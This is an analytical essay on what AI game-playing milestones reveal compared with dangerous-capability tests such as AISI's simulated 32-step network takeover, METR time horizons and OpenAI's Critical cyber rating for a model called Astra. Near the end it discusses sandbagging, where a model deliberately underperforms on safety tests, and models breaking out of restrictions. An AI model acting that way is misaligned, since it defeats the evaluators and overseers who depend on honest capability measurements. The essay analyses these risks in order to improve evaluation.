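"Blind," the key word in the World of Warcraft report, is the most misleading of the three. *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'* (Downing, 2026) reports that Astra cleared the starting zone for orc characters in 40 minutes without dying. It played on a private server through agent-wow, an open-source program that replaces the normal game client. "Blind" means that Astra had no picture. It relied on the network packets that the server sends to players and on SQL database files containing information about the game's quests.

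The word "blind" makes the feat sound harder than it was, because it suggests a person playing with a blank screen, who would be helpless. The packets have to contain everything a normal client needs to draw the scene, including where nearby creatures are. Astra could get exact positions from this data without recognising anything, which would have avoided the trouble it had with pigs in Minecraft. Quest data can also save a player from searching for a target. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five had similar advantages when they received game data directly, and their results, like Astra's, provided little evidence about vision.

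The task was also small, since a starting zone is where new players learn the controls and its enemies are weak. Clearing it in 40 minutes shows that Astra could follow a series of quests efficiently, but not that it could handle the difficult group fights the game is famous for.

The headline phrase "parsing raw server network packets" could also remind readers of hacking and alarm them unnecessarily. Every copy of World of Warcraft reads such packets, and agent-wow's developers had already written software that communicates with the server. Astra's use of this existing client was ordinary software use, though working out an undocumented network protocol by itself would have been relevant to its cyber abilities.

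### NetHack and a harness the model built

A less famous run provides better evidence about what Astra can do without a person's help. NetHack is a text-based dungeon game that generates new levels each time and deletes the character when it dies, so nobody can win by following a walkthrough move by move. Kenny, who describes the run in *An LLM Beat NetHack* (2026), had been trying to get language models to win the game since at least January, and thought he needed to design the harness carefully by hand. In September he let Astra build the harness, without writing or reading any of the code himself.

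Astra came close on its first attempt and won on its third, on 21 September, after 37,140 game turns. As far as Kenny can tell, this was the first recorded win by a language model agent. Astra's harness sent several actions at once, used small programs for tedious tasks and kept notes in files. Astra played on a public server, which published a record of the game.

Kenny calls the conditions "open book" because Astra could consult outside material, including the game's source code, and look up rules that a player would otherwise have to discover. Human players also read guides and sometimes the code, and Kenny argues that knowing what to do in NetHack is very different from doing it. Models could already explain the game's dangers well and still fail to act on that knowledge at the right moment. His point seems right, which makes the win good evidence of sustained, careful play, though not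 of learning an unknown game.

If Astra can build its own tools, it also deserves more credit, at least for NetHack. The objection to many of the Pokémon runs was that a clever developer did the hard part, and that would no longer apply. The same ability would make misuse easier, because a person with little technical skill wouldn't need to build a good harness first. As in the Pokémon runs, though, Astra could fail without consequences.

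## What tests on many and unfamiliar games show

Astra's wins at Portal and NetHack are weak evidence of how it would do at a racing game, or at a game that came out yesterday. In 2026 the game researcher Julian Togelius and colleagues argued that AI systems still fail at games they haven't seen, and that AGI is therefore far away. Several benchmarks now test models on many games, including some games made for the purpose. Their results for 2025 models mostly support Togelius, but they don't yet include Astra.

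### The argument about unseen games

According to NYU, the standard Togelius and colleagues have in mind is that a system should learn a game it has never encountered in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours, without practising it millions of times in simulation. Popular Science gives a more concrete version, in which a system has to win the top 100 games on Steam (an online shop for PC games) or Apple's App Store without training on any of them. Millions of people may have played these games, but they must be new to the system. Contamination makes it hard to establish that a game is new to a language model.

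The researchers find different faults with each type of current system. Reinforcement learning needs too much practice and produces agents that small changes can break. Planning programs like those for chess are more general, but they need a fast and accurate simulation of the game, which most modern video games can't provide. Language models learn mostly from text, and the researchers think these models have no good way to build up knowledge over a long period of play. Popular Science quotes the paper's prediction that a language model playing a game it hasn't seen will meet "almost certain failure".

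One figure in the same article makes the gap look smaller. An agent that learns by curiosity may need four million keyboard interactions, or about 37 hours of play, to finish a game, while people usually work out even completely new mechanics in under 10 hours. The two numbers don't measure quite the same thing, because finishing a game is harder than working out its mechanics. Even so, a factor of four is much smaller than the gap for DQN, which needed over 450 times as much practice as its human tester.

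NYU's summary doesn't name the language models behind the verdict. Togelius was blunter in an interview after updating an older game benchmark for language models. NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?* quotes him as saying, "They absolutely suck. All of them." The benchmark is probably *GVGAI-LLM* (2025), which he co-wrote. Its largest experiment used GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model already well behind the best at the time.

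Astra's near-perfect score on the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 contradicts "almost certain failure" as a general rule, though it doesn't meet the top-100 standard because those games are only small puzzles. The result partly supports the researchers' diagnosis, since Astra did far worse when the harness threw away its reasoning after every turn. NYU's summary says that fixing this problem would probably take entirely new architectures, but a memory feature was enough for these puzzles.

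Togelius and colleagues exempt programming from their argument. They treat it as a kind of game with clear rules and immediate feedback, and think AI systems have effectively mastered it through extensive training. This exception complicates their argument, because a model that is good at programming can sometimes turn a new game into a programming task. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a program that simulates a game, then used an ordinary search algorithm to plan moves with it. They tested this method on ten games, including four they had invented and five with hidden information. It matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on nine. The method should work best where a short program can capture the rules, so it doesn't answer the objection about modern video games.

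### Five benchmarks

VideoGameBench, which Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues (2025) built from 1990s commercial games, and GVGAI-LLM are now mainly of historical interest because they tested older models. The newer benchmarks are AI GameStore, by Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), SpeedrunBench, by Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues (2026), and AtariBench, by Fu, Huo and colleagues (2026). These three differ most in what they compare the models with and how they handle contamination.

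| Benchmark | Games | Models | Comparison | Protection against familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGameBench | 10 commercial games | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick | Progress through a walkthrough video | Three of the games are secret |
| GVGAI-LLM | 118 small games | GPT-4o-mini on all of them, nine models on six | Levels described as simple for people | Up to five layouts per game |
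| AI GameStore | 100 newly made games | GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Qwen3-VL-32B, Llama 4 Maverick | 106 people, two minutes per game | 90% of the games are private |
| SpeedrunBench | 9 games | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and seven others | Human world records | Obscure counterparts to famous games |
| AtariBench | 20 Atari games | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and six others | Random play and specialist agents | Little: the games are famous, and the prompt explains the rules |

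Neither SpeedrunBench nor AtariBench lists Astra among its models.

### Does pausing the game help?

VideoGameBench gives a model the raw picture, the controls and a short statement of the goal, with no maps, hints or data from the game's memory. The game keeps running while the model computes its next move. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 0.48% of the benchmark on average. It completed 4.8% of one game and failed to reach the first checkpoint in the other nine, which counted as zero. Pokémon Crystal was one of the nine, though the same model had finished Pokémon Blue with Joel Zhang's harness. The researchers attribute the difference to the harness's tools and to Zhang's direct instructions, such as "stay on floor B3F".

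Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues blame much of the failure on slow responses, since an enemy may have moved by the time the model decides to shoot. They therefore made a version called Lite, in which the game pauses while the model works. Gemini scored 1.6% on Lite, about three times its original score, but this is poor evidence that speed was the main problem. The score may have risen only because it was averaged over three games instead of ten, since only three of the Lite games belong to the test set. Completing 4.8% of one game and none of the others gives an average of exactly 1.6% over three games, or 0.48% over ten. If the scores were calculated this way, pausing did not increase the progress measured at checkpoints, though Gemini might still have played better between them.

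AtariBench is better evidence, because the game always pauses and the models still play badly. A model sees recent frames and chooses up to ten actions, each lasting a tenth of a second. Each run covers 30 seconds of play. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had the best average ranks among the language models. Fu and colleagues could find specialist agents, each trained by reinforcement learning on a single game, for 16 of the games, and these agents came first on 14 of them.

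Fu and colleagues also examined what went wrong. They sampled 300 turns by three strong models and had GPT-5.6 Sol judge each one, using the frames that followed as evidence. It found 106 failures:

- 41 involved the motion of an object or where it was heading.
- 27 were bad decisions or controls.
- 19 were mistakes about relative position.
- 15 were failures to see or recognise something.
- 4 involved exploration or the rules.

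In Breakout, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro described the ball as moving down and to the right when it was moving down and to the left, then moved the paddle right five times. Few errors were about the rules, as expected, because the prompt explains them. AtariBench is therefore a good test of seeing and reacting but a poor test of learning an unfamiliar game.

Giving the models more history sometimes made them perform worse. For 28 cases involving a mistake about position, Fu and colleagues asked the models again, both with the full history and with only the current frame. The models made position errors in 11 cases with the history and in three without it. In some of these errors, they were apparently describing where a car or a fish had been a moment earlier. Keeping more of the past helped Astra greatly on ARC-AGI-3, but nothing in those games moves until the player acts, so old observations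 are less likely to mislead.

These weaknesses may already be shrinking. As a check on the judge, Fu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, the same short questions about game frames that they had given the other models. On motion, the largest category of failure, it got 93% of the questions right, while the best of the other models got 74%. It didn't play the games, so this doesn't show how well it would have done in them.

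### Games made for the test

AI GameStore comes closest to the test that Togelius and colleagues propose. Ying and colleagues started with about 7,500 entries from the App Store's charts, plus popular independent games from Steam. They kept well-reviewed games that a person could play within a few minutes and that a program could score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote a simple version of each game. A researcher played it and asked for corrections until it worked, which took about 30 minutes per game.

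The 106 human players, recruited online, each played ten of the 100 games for two minutes each, which gives about ten or eleven people per game. The models played each game three times. The harness paused the game every second to let the model choose its moves and update its notes, so two minutes of play took most models at least 20 minutes. The best model scored 8.5% of the human median.

That figure depends heavily on how Ying and colleagues combined the scores. They used a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and then takes a root, so very low scores reduce it sharply. They counted anything below 1% of the human median as 1%, so that a single zero wouldn't make the whole result zero. Suppose a model gets this minimum on 35 games and 25% on the other 65. Its ordinary average is 16.6%, but its geometric mean is 8.1%. If the minimum were 0.1% instead, the geometric mean would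 be 3.6% for the same play.

The real results were close to the invented numbers in that example. All the models made almost no progress on 30–40% of the games. Where they did make progress, they usually scored between 10% and 30% of the human median, though they beat it on a few easy games. The best model's 8.5% therefore does not mean that it was a twelfth as good as a person at a typical game.

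Ying and colleagues had three people rate how much each game relies on each of seven abilities. The models did worst on games that require memory, planning or working out how an unfamiliar game behaves. They were close to human level mainly on games that required only one ability, and did worse the more abilities a game required. They scored about the same on puzzles and turn-based games as on the other games, so slow reactions don't explain the result.

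The games are partly familiar. People who compared clips rated the new versions' mechanics 85.6 out of 100 for similarity to the originals, compared with 16.8 for unrelated games. A model that had read about the originals would have had an advantage, as would a person who had played them. This makes the low scores more striking, but a future high score could partly reflect knowledge of popular games, even if the code stays private.

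All seven models date from 2025, so these results are out of date too. They also don't rank those models well, since the differences between the top six, which must include some small or cheap ones, weren't statistically significant. If Astra were run on the private games, a score near the human median would show that its skill on ARC-AGI-3 extends to games with movement, physics and scoring. Another score around 10% would suggest that it is good at a particular kind of puzzle.

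GVGAI-LLM offers more variety but less evidence about strong models. GPT-4o-mini played every level twice and failed most of them, including small ones that a person would find easy. The researchers attribute the failures to weak symbolic reasoning and poor spatial decisions. They used these results to choose six games of varying type and difficulty on which to compare nine models. This was a sensible way to save money, but one small model's failures on 118 games can't support a claim about all language models.

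### Speedruns and the obscure twin

Testing whether models can finish a game doesn't show which is better once they all can. SpeedrunBench instead measures how fast a model reaches a goal, such as the end of a level or the first badge in Pokémon, and compares its time with the human record. This is a far harder standard than AI GameStore's, and a model that falls short of it may still be faster than nearly everyone who has played the game.

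Three models earned the first Pokémon badge in live play. At the Game Boy's speed of about 60 frames per second, Opus 5 took 45 minutes of game time, GPT-5.6 Sol took 79 minutes and Grok 4.6 took 133 minutes. The human record is about 11 minutes. All three models would get the same score on a test that measured only completion, although the slowest took almost three times as long as the fastest.

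In the benchmark's other mode, the model writes the full list of button presses for a run without watching the game. It then learns whether the run reached the goal and how many frames it took, and edits the list, usually for 200 rounds. Fujinuma and colleagues found that models often did worse when given a slow run to start from. On a level of SuperTux, a free game similar to Super Mario, the starting run took 9,498 frames. DeepSeek V4 Pro kept refining that slow route and only got it down to 9,428 frames, but when it started with nothing, it found a run of 1,918 frames. The other models that finished the level both ways showed the same pattern.

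More trial and error fixed this. When the researchers let DeepSeek V4 Pro test up to 200 versions in each round, it abandoned the slow route and got within 7% of the human record. On a level of Super Mario Land, GLM 5.2 got within 3% after about 220,000 runs over 114 hours. This process is more like AlphaGo Zero's millions of practice games than like a person learning to play well. The results show what a language model can do when a computer checks every attempt and failed attempts have no consequences.

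SpeedrunBench also includes an unusually direct test of contamination. Tuxemon is an open-source game of the same kind as Pokémon, but far less has been written about it online. Ten models tried to improve a starting run in each game. None cut the Pokémon run by more than 1%, while GLM 5.3 and Grok 4.6 cut the Tuxemon run by 6.9% and 5.9%. Four of the ten never produced a Tuxemon run of their own that reached the goal. The rank correlation between the two games was −0.18, where 1 would mean the models came in the same order and −1 would mean the order was reversed.

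Fujinuma and colleagues have too little data to support their conclusion that results on a popular game don't predict performance on an unfamiliar one. With ten models, a correlation of −0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.5. The Pokémon ranking also depends on differences of less than 1%, which may be mostly luck. The design is excellent, though, and the same comparison would be very useful in live play, where models differ much more. The results closest to a human record in the main tests came on SuperTux, another obscure game, so unfamiliarity doesn't always hurt performance.

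### What a correlation between tests can show

Researchers often look for transfer by checking whether models that do well on a game also do well on other tests. A correlation could mean that the game and the other test require the same skill, or that the better models are better at everything because their developers used more data, more computing power and better training.

For comparison, among phones sold since 2010, those with better cameras also tend to have more storage because newer phones improved in both, but adding storage to a phone doesn't improve its photographs.

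Differences in overall quality between models can produce a very high correlation between two tests. Suppose a model's score on a game and its score on another test are each the sum of its overall quality and a separate skill that only that test requires. If overall quality varies across models with a variance of 9 and each separate skill with a variance of 1, the correlation between the scores is 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9. Among models of equal overall quality, the correlation is zero. Training a model on the game wouldn't improve its score on the other test in this example, though a researcher who saw only the 0.9 might conclude that it would.

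A low correlation is also hard to interpret. Karten and colleagues found that standard benchmarks explained little of the variation in Pokémon battle performance, which might mean that battling requires something those benchmarks don't measure. Noise from a small number of battles or models would also lower the correlation. On AI GameStore, many scores at the minimum would make any correlation hard to detect.

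*lmgame-Bench*, which Hu, Huo and colleagues presented in 2026, tests for transfer in two ways. Fujinuma and colleagues describe it as a set of games that helps models with perception and memory, standardises the instructions and screens for contamination. Hu, Huo and colleagues correlated the game scores with other benchmarks and found that each game was related to a different mix of abilities. They also trained a model on a single game by reinforcement learning, and it improved at games it had not practised and at planning tasks outside games.

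The training experiment is the stronger evidence because it compares the same model before and after training, so the developer's budget can't explain the gain. But the model may have become better at planning, or it may have become better at giving valid answers over many turns, which would help with both games and planning puzzles. Planning puzzles are also similar to games, so improvement on them is some evidence of transfer, but it doesn't show that practice at a game would make a model better at biology or at running a company.

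The specialist Atari agents beat the best language models at most of the games the agents trained on but can't do anything else, so their success at one game predicts nothing about other tasks. A language model that plays a game well has usually learned some of its skill outside that game. Its success is therefore better evidence of general ability, provided that the skill didn't come from a walkthrough or from training on very similar games.

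### Which abilities games measure

Games are best at measuring whether a system can keep track of a changing situation and pursue a known goal through many dependent steps. Games can score this ability exactly, and question-and-answer tests barely measure it. Newly made games are also good for testing whether a system can work out rules by experiment, and fast games test whether it can see and respond to motion. A model can be strong in one of these abilities and weak in another, so a single score for "game playing" hides these differences.

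Ying and colleagues argue that people invent games to practise the skills they need in life, so a system that could learn all the games people might enjoy would have something like human general intelligence. That may be true of all possible games, but the ones that make good tests are an unusual selection. AI GameStore kept games that last a few minutes, need no specialist knowledge and produce a score, whereas much important work takes months, depends on expert knowledge and has no agreed measure of success. Ying and colleagues acknowledge part of this, and intend to add longer games that require more planning and involve more complicated social situations.

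Games also favour human players. Togelius and colleagues, quoted in Popular Science, write that good games are "expertly tailored to human capabilities, intuition, and common sense". A person knows that a ledge is something to jump from and a key is something to pick up. A model's failure may show that it lacks this background, which matters when judging how closely it resembles a person. The failure is much weaker evidence that the model is incapable in general, since Togelius and colleagues expect systems that they credit with mastering programming to fail at a new video game.

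## Game milestones beside tests of dangerous capabilities

AI developers and government institutes test directly for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or automate AI research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that lists the capabilities that would require stronger protections. None of these frameworks uses game play as a threshold.

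### What the frameworks count as dangerous

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such frameworks. The main component of these frameworks is the capability threshold, a level at which a particular ability would pose a severe risk and the developer would need new safeguards. The table summarizes the main thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A zero-day is a software flaw that its maker doesn't yet know about.

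| Area | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | High: gives novices meaningful help with known threats. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people | Significantly helps people with basic technical training, or replaces the scarce experts needed for new weapons | Helps actors with low or medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
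| Cyberattack | High: removes bottlenecks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets. Critical: finds and exploits zero-days in many hardened critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal | No threshold | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| AI research | High: equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automates AI research | Replaces all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Substantially accelerates AI progress, or fully automates any Google team that works on AI capabilities |
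| Games | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI systems that could sabotage important work, and Google DeepMind has an exploratory one for systems that could manipulate people. An older Anthropic policy did mention a game, but as an example of something harmless. Its lowest risk level covered basic systems "like a chess bot", according to AI Productivity, a website about AI tools.

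OpenAI's criteria explain why games are missing. The company tracks an ability closely only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, defined as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The ability must also be measurable, and the harm must be something people couldn't already cause with the tools of 2021 and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Playing games is easy to measure, but it fails the first condition because the ability to earn a Pokémon badge couldn't lead to harm on that scale without some other ability.

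The biological thresholds depend on uplift, the difference a model makes to what people can do. Suppose 20 of 100 novices complete a laboratory task with ordinary tools, and 22 of another 100 complete it with a model's help. The uplift is two percentage points, even if the model answers nearly every biology question correctly. Uplift, like a game score, depends on a baseline, and the companies use different baselines. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons gives the best models of 2023 as an example of a baseline.

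Game results could still influence a decision indirectly. Google DeepMind uses general benchmarks, in part, to check whether a new version of a model has improved enough to need a fresh safety assessment, so a large gain on a test like ARC-AGI-3 could reasonably prompt a closer look. The company also tries to give its models suitable harnesses and enough computing power when it tests for dangerous capabilities, because anyone who misuses a model will do the same.

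The frameworks leave a lot to each company's judgement, which makes outside tests useful. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI's document contains almost nothing about the tests behind its thresholds, and *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises Google DeepMind's for limited external accountability.

### A network attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network that an AI agent has to take over. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to gaining full control of it. AISI's researchers first estimated that a human expert would need about 14 hours, and the institute later put it at 20 hours.

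The researchers published their first results in March 2026. They let each model write up to 10 million tokens per attempt. GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no skill from the person running the model. The best single attempt completed 22 steps, but no model finished.

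In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, completing all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with about 16 for Opus 4.6. If the steps were equally hard and independent, a 30% chance of finishing would mean about 96.3% reliability per step, and the average attempt would complete about 18 steps. The actual average of 22 suggests that failures were concentrated later in the attack.

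The average number of steps is a better measure of whether this was a jump than the success rate, which went from zero to 30%. From GPT-4o to Opus 4.6, the average rose by about eight steps in 18 months. If the larger token limit would have raised every score by 59%, that pace would be about 0.7 steps per month. Mythos Preview then gained six steps in roughly two months, about four times as fast. There were only ten attempts, and the steps aren't equally difficult, but this is still better evidence of a jump than most game milestones provide. It also concerns an ability with a clear route to harm.

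The test is also easier than a real attack in some ways. The network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company. The result shows that the model can carry out a long attack on a weakly defended network when it has a starting point inside and plenty of computing power.

### How METR measures long tasks

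METR's time horizon covers a wider range of work. The organisation times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning, then has models attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve to each model's results to find the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. A model that works quickly therefore doesn't get a shorter horizon.

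In January 2026 METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, the task length at which it would succeed about half the time. This doesn't show that the model could work reliably for over five hours. As an invented example, suppose the odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles. The model would then succeed at 80% of tasks that take a person 80 minutes and 20% of those that take about 21 hours.

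A model's time horizon can be very different from the length of a game it can finish. METR put GPT-5's time horizon at 214 minutes, yet GPT-5 had finished Pokémon Red, which takes an average person about 26 hours, or more than seven times as long. Most of Pokémon consists of short problems, and a player who makes a mistake usually loses only time, whereas one early mistake in METR's tasks can ruin the final result.

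METR also considers the measure unreliable above 16 hours, because too few of its current tasks are long enough. Its estimate for Mythos Preview is "at least 16 hours".

### What Astra's Critical rating rested on

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites expert assessments and internal tests of programming and cybersecurity from the previous few days. After more testing, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). No OpenAI model had received that rating before.

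The launch post two days later gave details. OpenAI had run Astra without its usual safeguards on several tests, of which these are the most informative:

| Test | What it measures | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turning known flaws into working attacks | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | The same for flaws from the previous three months | 5.5% | 39.0% |
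| SRE-Bench | Working out what a program does without its source code | 55.9% | 88.0% |

OpenAI made the second test to reduce contamination, since the models might have read about the older flaws during training. Both models scored far lower on the recent flaws. Contamination may not explain the whole drop, because the older flaws may also have been easier. Astra's advantage is clearest on the recent flaws, where it scored seven times as high as the other model.

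None of these scores alone matches the definition of Critical, which requires zero-days in many hardened systems and no human intervention. The expert assessments are closer, because the experts found that Astra could use previously unknown flaws to run its own code in hardened web browsers and to gain extra privileges in hardened operating systems. OpenAI doesn't say in its post how many systems the experts tried, so outsiders can't check whether Astra meets the "many" requirement.

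None of the reasons for the possible Critical rating involved a game. OpenAI raised that possibility almost four weeks before ARC Prize published Astra's scores, and before the Portal and NetHack runs, so the public game results gave no early warning of the danger.

Under OpenAI's framework, a Critical rating also requires the company to halt further development of the model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August the company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing power.

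### Seven models, two kinds of result

The table sets game results beside safety findings for models from 2025 and 2026.

| Date | Model | Game result | Safety finding | Basis of the finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Reportedly the version of ChatGPT that lost to an Atari chess program | 1.7 of 32 steps in AISI's test | An August 2024 version, 10 million tokens per attempt |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | No well-known milestone | Treated as High in biology and chemistry | Precaution, without definitive evidence |
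| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Finished Pokémon Red with a custom harness | Time horizon of 214 minutes | METR's timed tasks |
| January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Pokémon Red unfinished | Time horizon of 320 minutes | METR's timed tasks |
| February–March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Stuck in Pokémon Red; 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 | 9.8 of 32 steps in AISI's test | 10 million tokens per attempt |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | No well-known milestone | Completed AISI's test in 3 of 10 attempts; Anthropic withheld it from general release | AISI's test; flaws the model found and exploited in real software |
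| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with memory; finished Portal; won NetHack | Critical in cybersecurity | Exploit tests and expert assessments |

The most useful comparison is between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in August 2025. Mint reported in January 2026 that Opus 4.5 was still trying, but its time horizon, as measured by METR, was about 50% longer than GPT-5's. METR's March correction lowered recent values by up to 20%, which isn't enough to reverse the order. The most likely explanation is that GPT-5 had a more elaborate harness, which affected the Pokémon results, so METR's results come closer to comparing the models themselves than the Pokémon results do.

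Mythos Preview is the most worrying case for anyone who relies on games for a warning. When Anthropic announced it in April, no Claude model had publicly finished a Pokémon game, so Anthropic's Pokémon stream gave no reason to expect a model that could take over a simulated company network. No threshold triggered Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview either, because its policy has none for cyberattacks.

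Astra fits the opposite pattern, with impressive game results and a Critical rating in the same month. Both probably come from the same general improvement in the model, including better memory and planning, but one coincidence is too little evidence to judge how strong that connection is.

A finer measure of game play would have been more informative than the milestones. Anyone following the step counts in Pokémon Red would have seen Claude improving quickly well before Opus 4.7 finished the game, but would not have learned from them that it was also getting better at cyberattacks.

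### The chatbot that lost to an Atari

People also infer that a system is harmless because it plays a game badly. In June 2025 Robert Caruso, an engineer at the software company Citrix, described a match in which ChatGPT lost badly to *Video Chess*, a 1979 game for the Atari 2600. He ran the game in an emulator at its beginner level. By his account, ChatGPT confused rooks with bishops, overlooked simple threats and kept losing track of the pieces, and he spent about 90 minutes correcting its mistakes about the board. Switching from the Atari's symbols to standard chess notation didn't help.

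The story spread widely, and much of the coverage made fun of AI. A program running on a 1970s chip had beaten a product that some people expected to replace office workers.

The match was a poor test of chess ability and an even worse test of general ability. The Atari program stores the exact position of every piece and can't make an illegal move, whereas ChatGPT had to reconstruct the board from a long conversation. A simple program that gave ChatGPT the current position and the legal moves on every turn would probably have prevented many of the errors. This was also a single informal match, described by the person who ran it. Two months later, according to Mint, OpenAI's o3 won a chess tournament on Google's Game Arena, a platform where AI models compete against each other.

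The match revealed a weakness that may matter for work, since a system that can't keep track of 32 pieces may also lose track of the computers on a network or the files in a large project. But that weakness has little to do with whether a chatbot can explain a laboratory technique to a novice.

In the same month, on 17 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites, run code and work through tasks on its own virtual computer. As a precaution, OpenAI treated it as having reached the company's High threshold in biology and chemistry, and switched on the corresponding safeguards. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but couldn't rule this out with enough confidence.

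No one showed that a single system was both too weak for Atari chess and dangerous in biology. Caruso's chess test reportedly used GPT-4o in an ordinary chat, while ChatGPT agent used a different model with tools. The two events show only that the chess result was a bad guide to what OpenAI would release five weeks later, and that a precautionary rating shouldn't count as proof of danger.

Opus 4.5 is a clearer example because the same model was stuck in a children's game and had one of the longest time horizons METR had measured. It would have been a serious mistake to infer from its failures in Silph Co. that it couldn't complete hours of skilled programming work.

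### Planning, memory and exploration

The best argument for taking games seriously is that harmful tasks use some of the same abilities. An attacker on an unfamiliar network, like a player in Pokémon or NetHack, has to explore, remember which routes are blocked, keep a plan in mind and recover when something fails. The skill that ARC-AGI-3 tests would also help a model find unexpected behaviour in software.

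The companies accept part of this argument. Google DeepMind expects any risk assessment to involve general abilities such as agency, reasoning and tool use. OpenAI has a research category called long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a sequence of actions long enough to cause a High-level harm, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI considers this ability important in combination with others, but not dangerous on its own. A model that can break out of its restrictions and pursue a goal for days could make every other risk harder to control.

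Games have two further advantages. Anyone can watch a Pokémon stream, whereas a company may have good reasons to keep the details of a weapons-related test of a model secret. Games might also help reveal sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a danger test. OpenAI lists sandbagging among its research categories. A model that recognised a safety test and held back might still show its full ability to plan in a game, and a large difference between the two performances would be a useful clue.

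But a test like AISI's already measures planning, memory and exploration in the setting where they would cause harm. An agent can't finish the test's 32 steps without all three, and it also needs knowledge of networks and skill at exploiting them, which a game doesn't measure. Evaluators learn much more about whether a model can attack a network from ten attempts on a simulated one than from a hundred games of NetHack. A strong game result could raise suspicion of sandbagging, but it couldn't reveal the hidden cyber skill. OpenAI's approach is to find a way of testing that overcomes sandbagging, or to assume a cautious upper limit for the model's ability.

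Both sides can be right, depending on which other tests exist. Game results are most informative when a model, such as one from a small developer, has no good published safety tests. They add little once a direct test of a dangerous capability has given a clear result.

### How far a milestone should move an estimate

Bayes' rule makes this disagreement more precise. It describes how to update a probability after new evidence:

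new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the milestone if the model has the dangerous capability, divided by the probability of the milestone if it doesn't. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a new model can carry out a serious cyberattack alone. The model then finishes a difficult game. If a model with the capability is twice as likely to finish the game as a model without it, the new odds are 2 to 9, or a probability of about 18%. If it is only 1.1 times as likely, the probability rises to about 11%.

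| Estimate before the milestone | Twice as likely with the capability | 1.1 times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 18.2% | 10.9% |
| 50% | 66.7% | 52.4% |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the ratios for real games, but the circumstances of a run suggest whether the ratio should be high or low. The ratio is close to 1 when a developer repairs the harness 474 times, as in the Jev run, because a weak model can finish too with that much help. It is also close to 1 for a game that nearly every current model can finish. It should be higher, perhaps 2 or more, when the winning model built its own harness, as Astra did in NetHack.

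For comparison, suppose a model with the capability would complete a simulated attack 60% of the time and a model without it 3% of the time. Success is then 20 times as likely with the capability, so one success raises the 10% estimate to 69%. A direct test can therefore justify more alarm than a game can.

If Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, Portal and NetHack were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 2, together they would raise a 10% probability to 47%. But all three probably reflect the same improvements in memory and planning, so the second and third add much less information, and multiplying the ratios would count the same evidence three times. A game result that arrives after a successful cyber test also adds little, because most of what the game could reveal is already known.

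Knowing that dangerous models are twice as likely to finish a game isn't enough to calculate how much a failure should lower the estimate. If dangerous models finish a game 80% of the time and other models 40%, a failure reduces the 10% estimate to 3.6%. If the figures are 20% and 10%, success is still twice as likely for dangerous models, but a failure reduces the estimate only to 9%, because most of them would fail such a hard game anyway. ChatGPT's defeat at chess was probably even weaker evidence about biology, since chess in an ordinary chat depends heavily on a skill that is hardly needed to help a novice in a laboratory.

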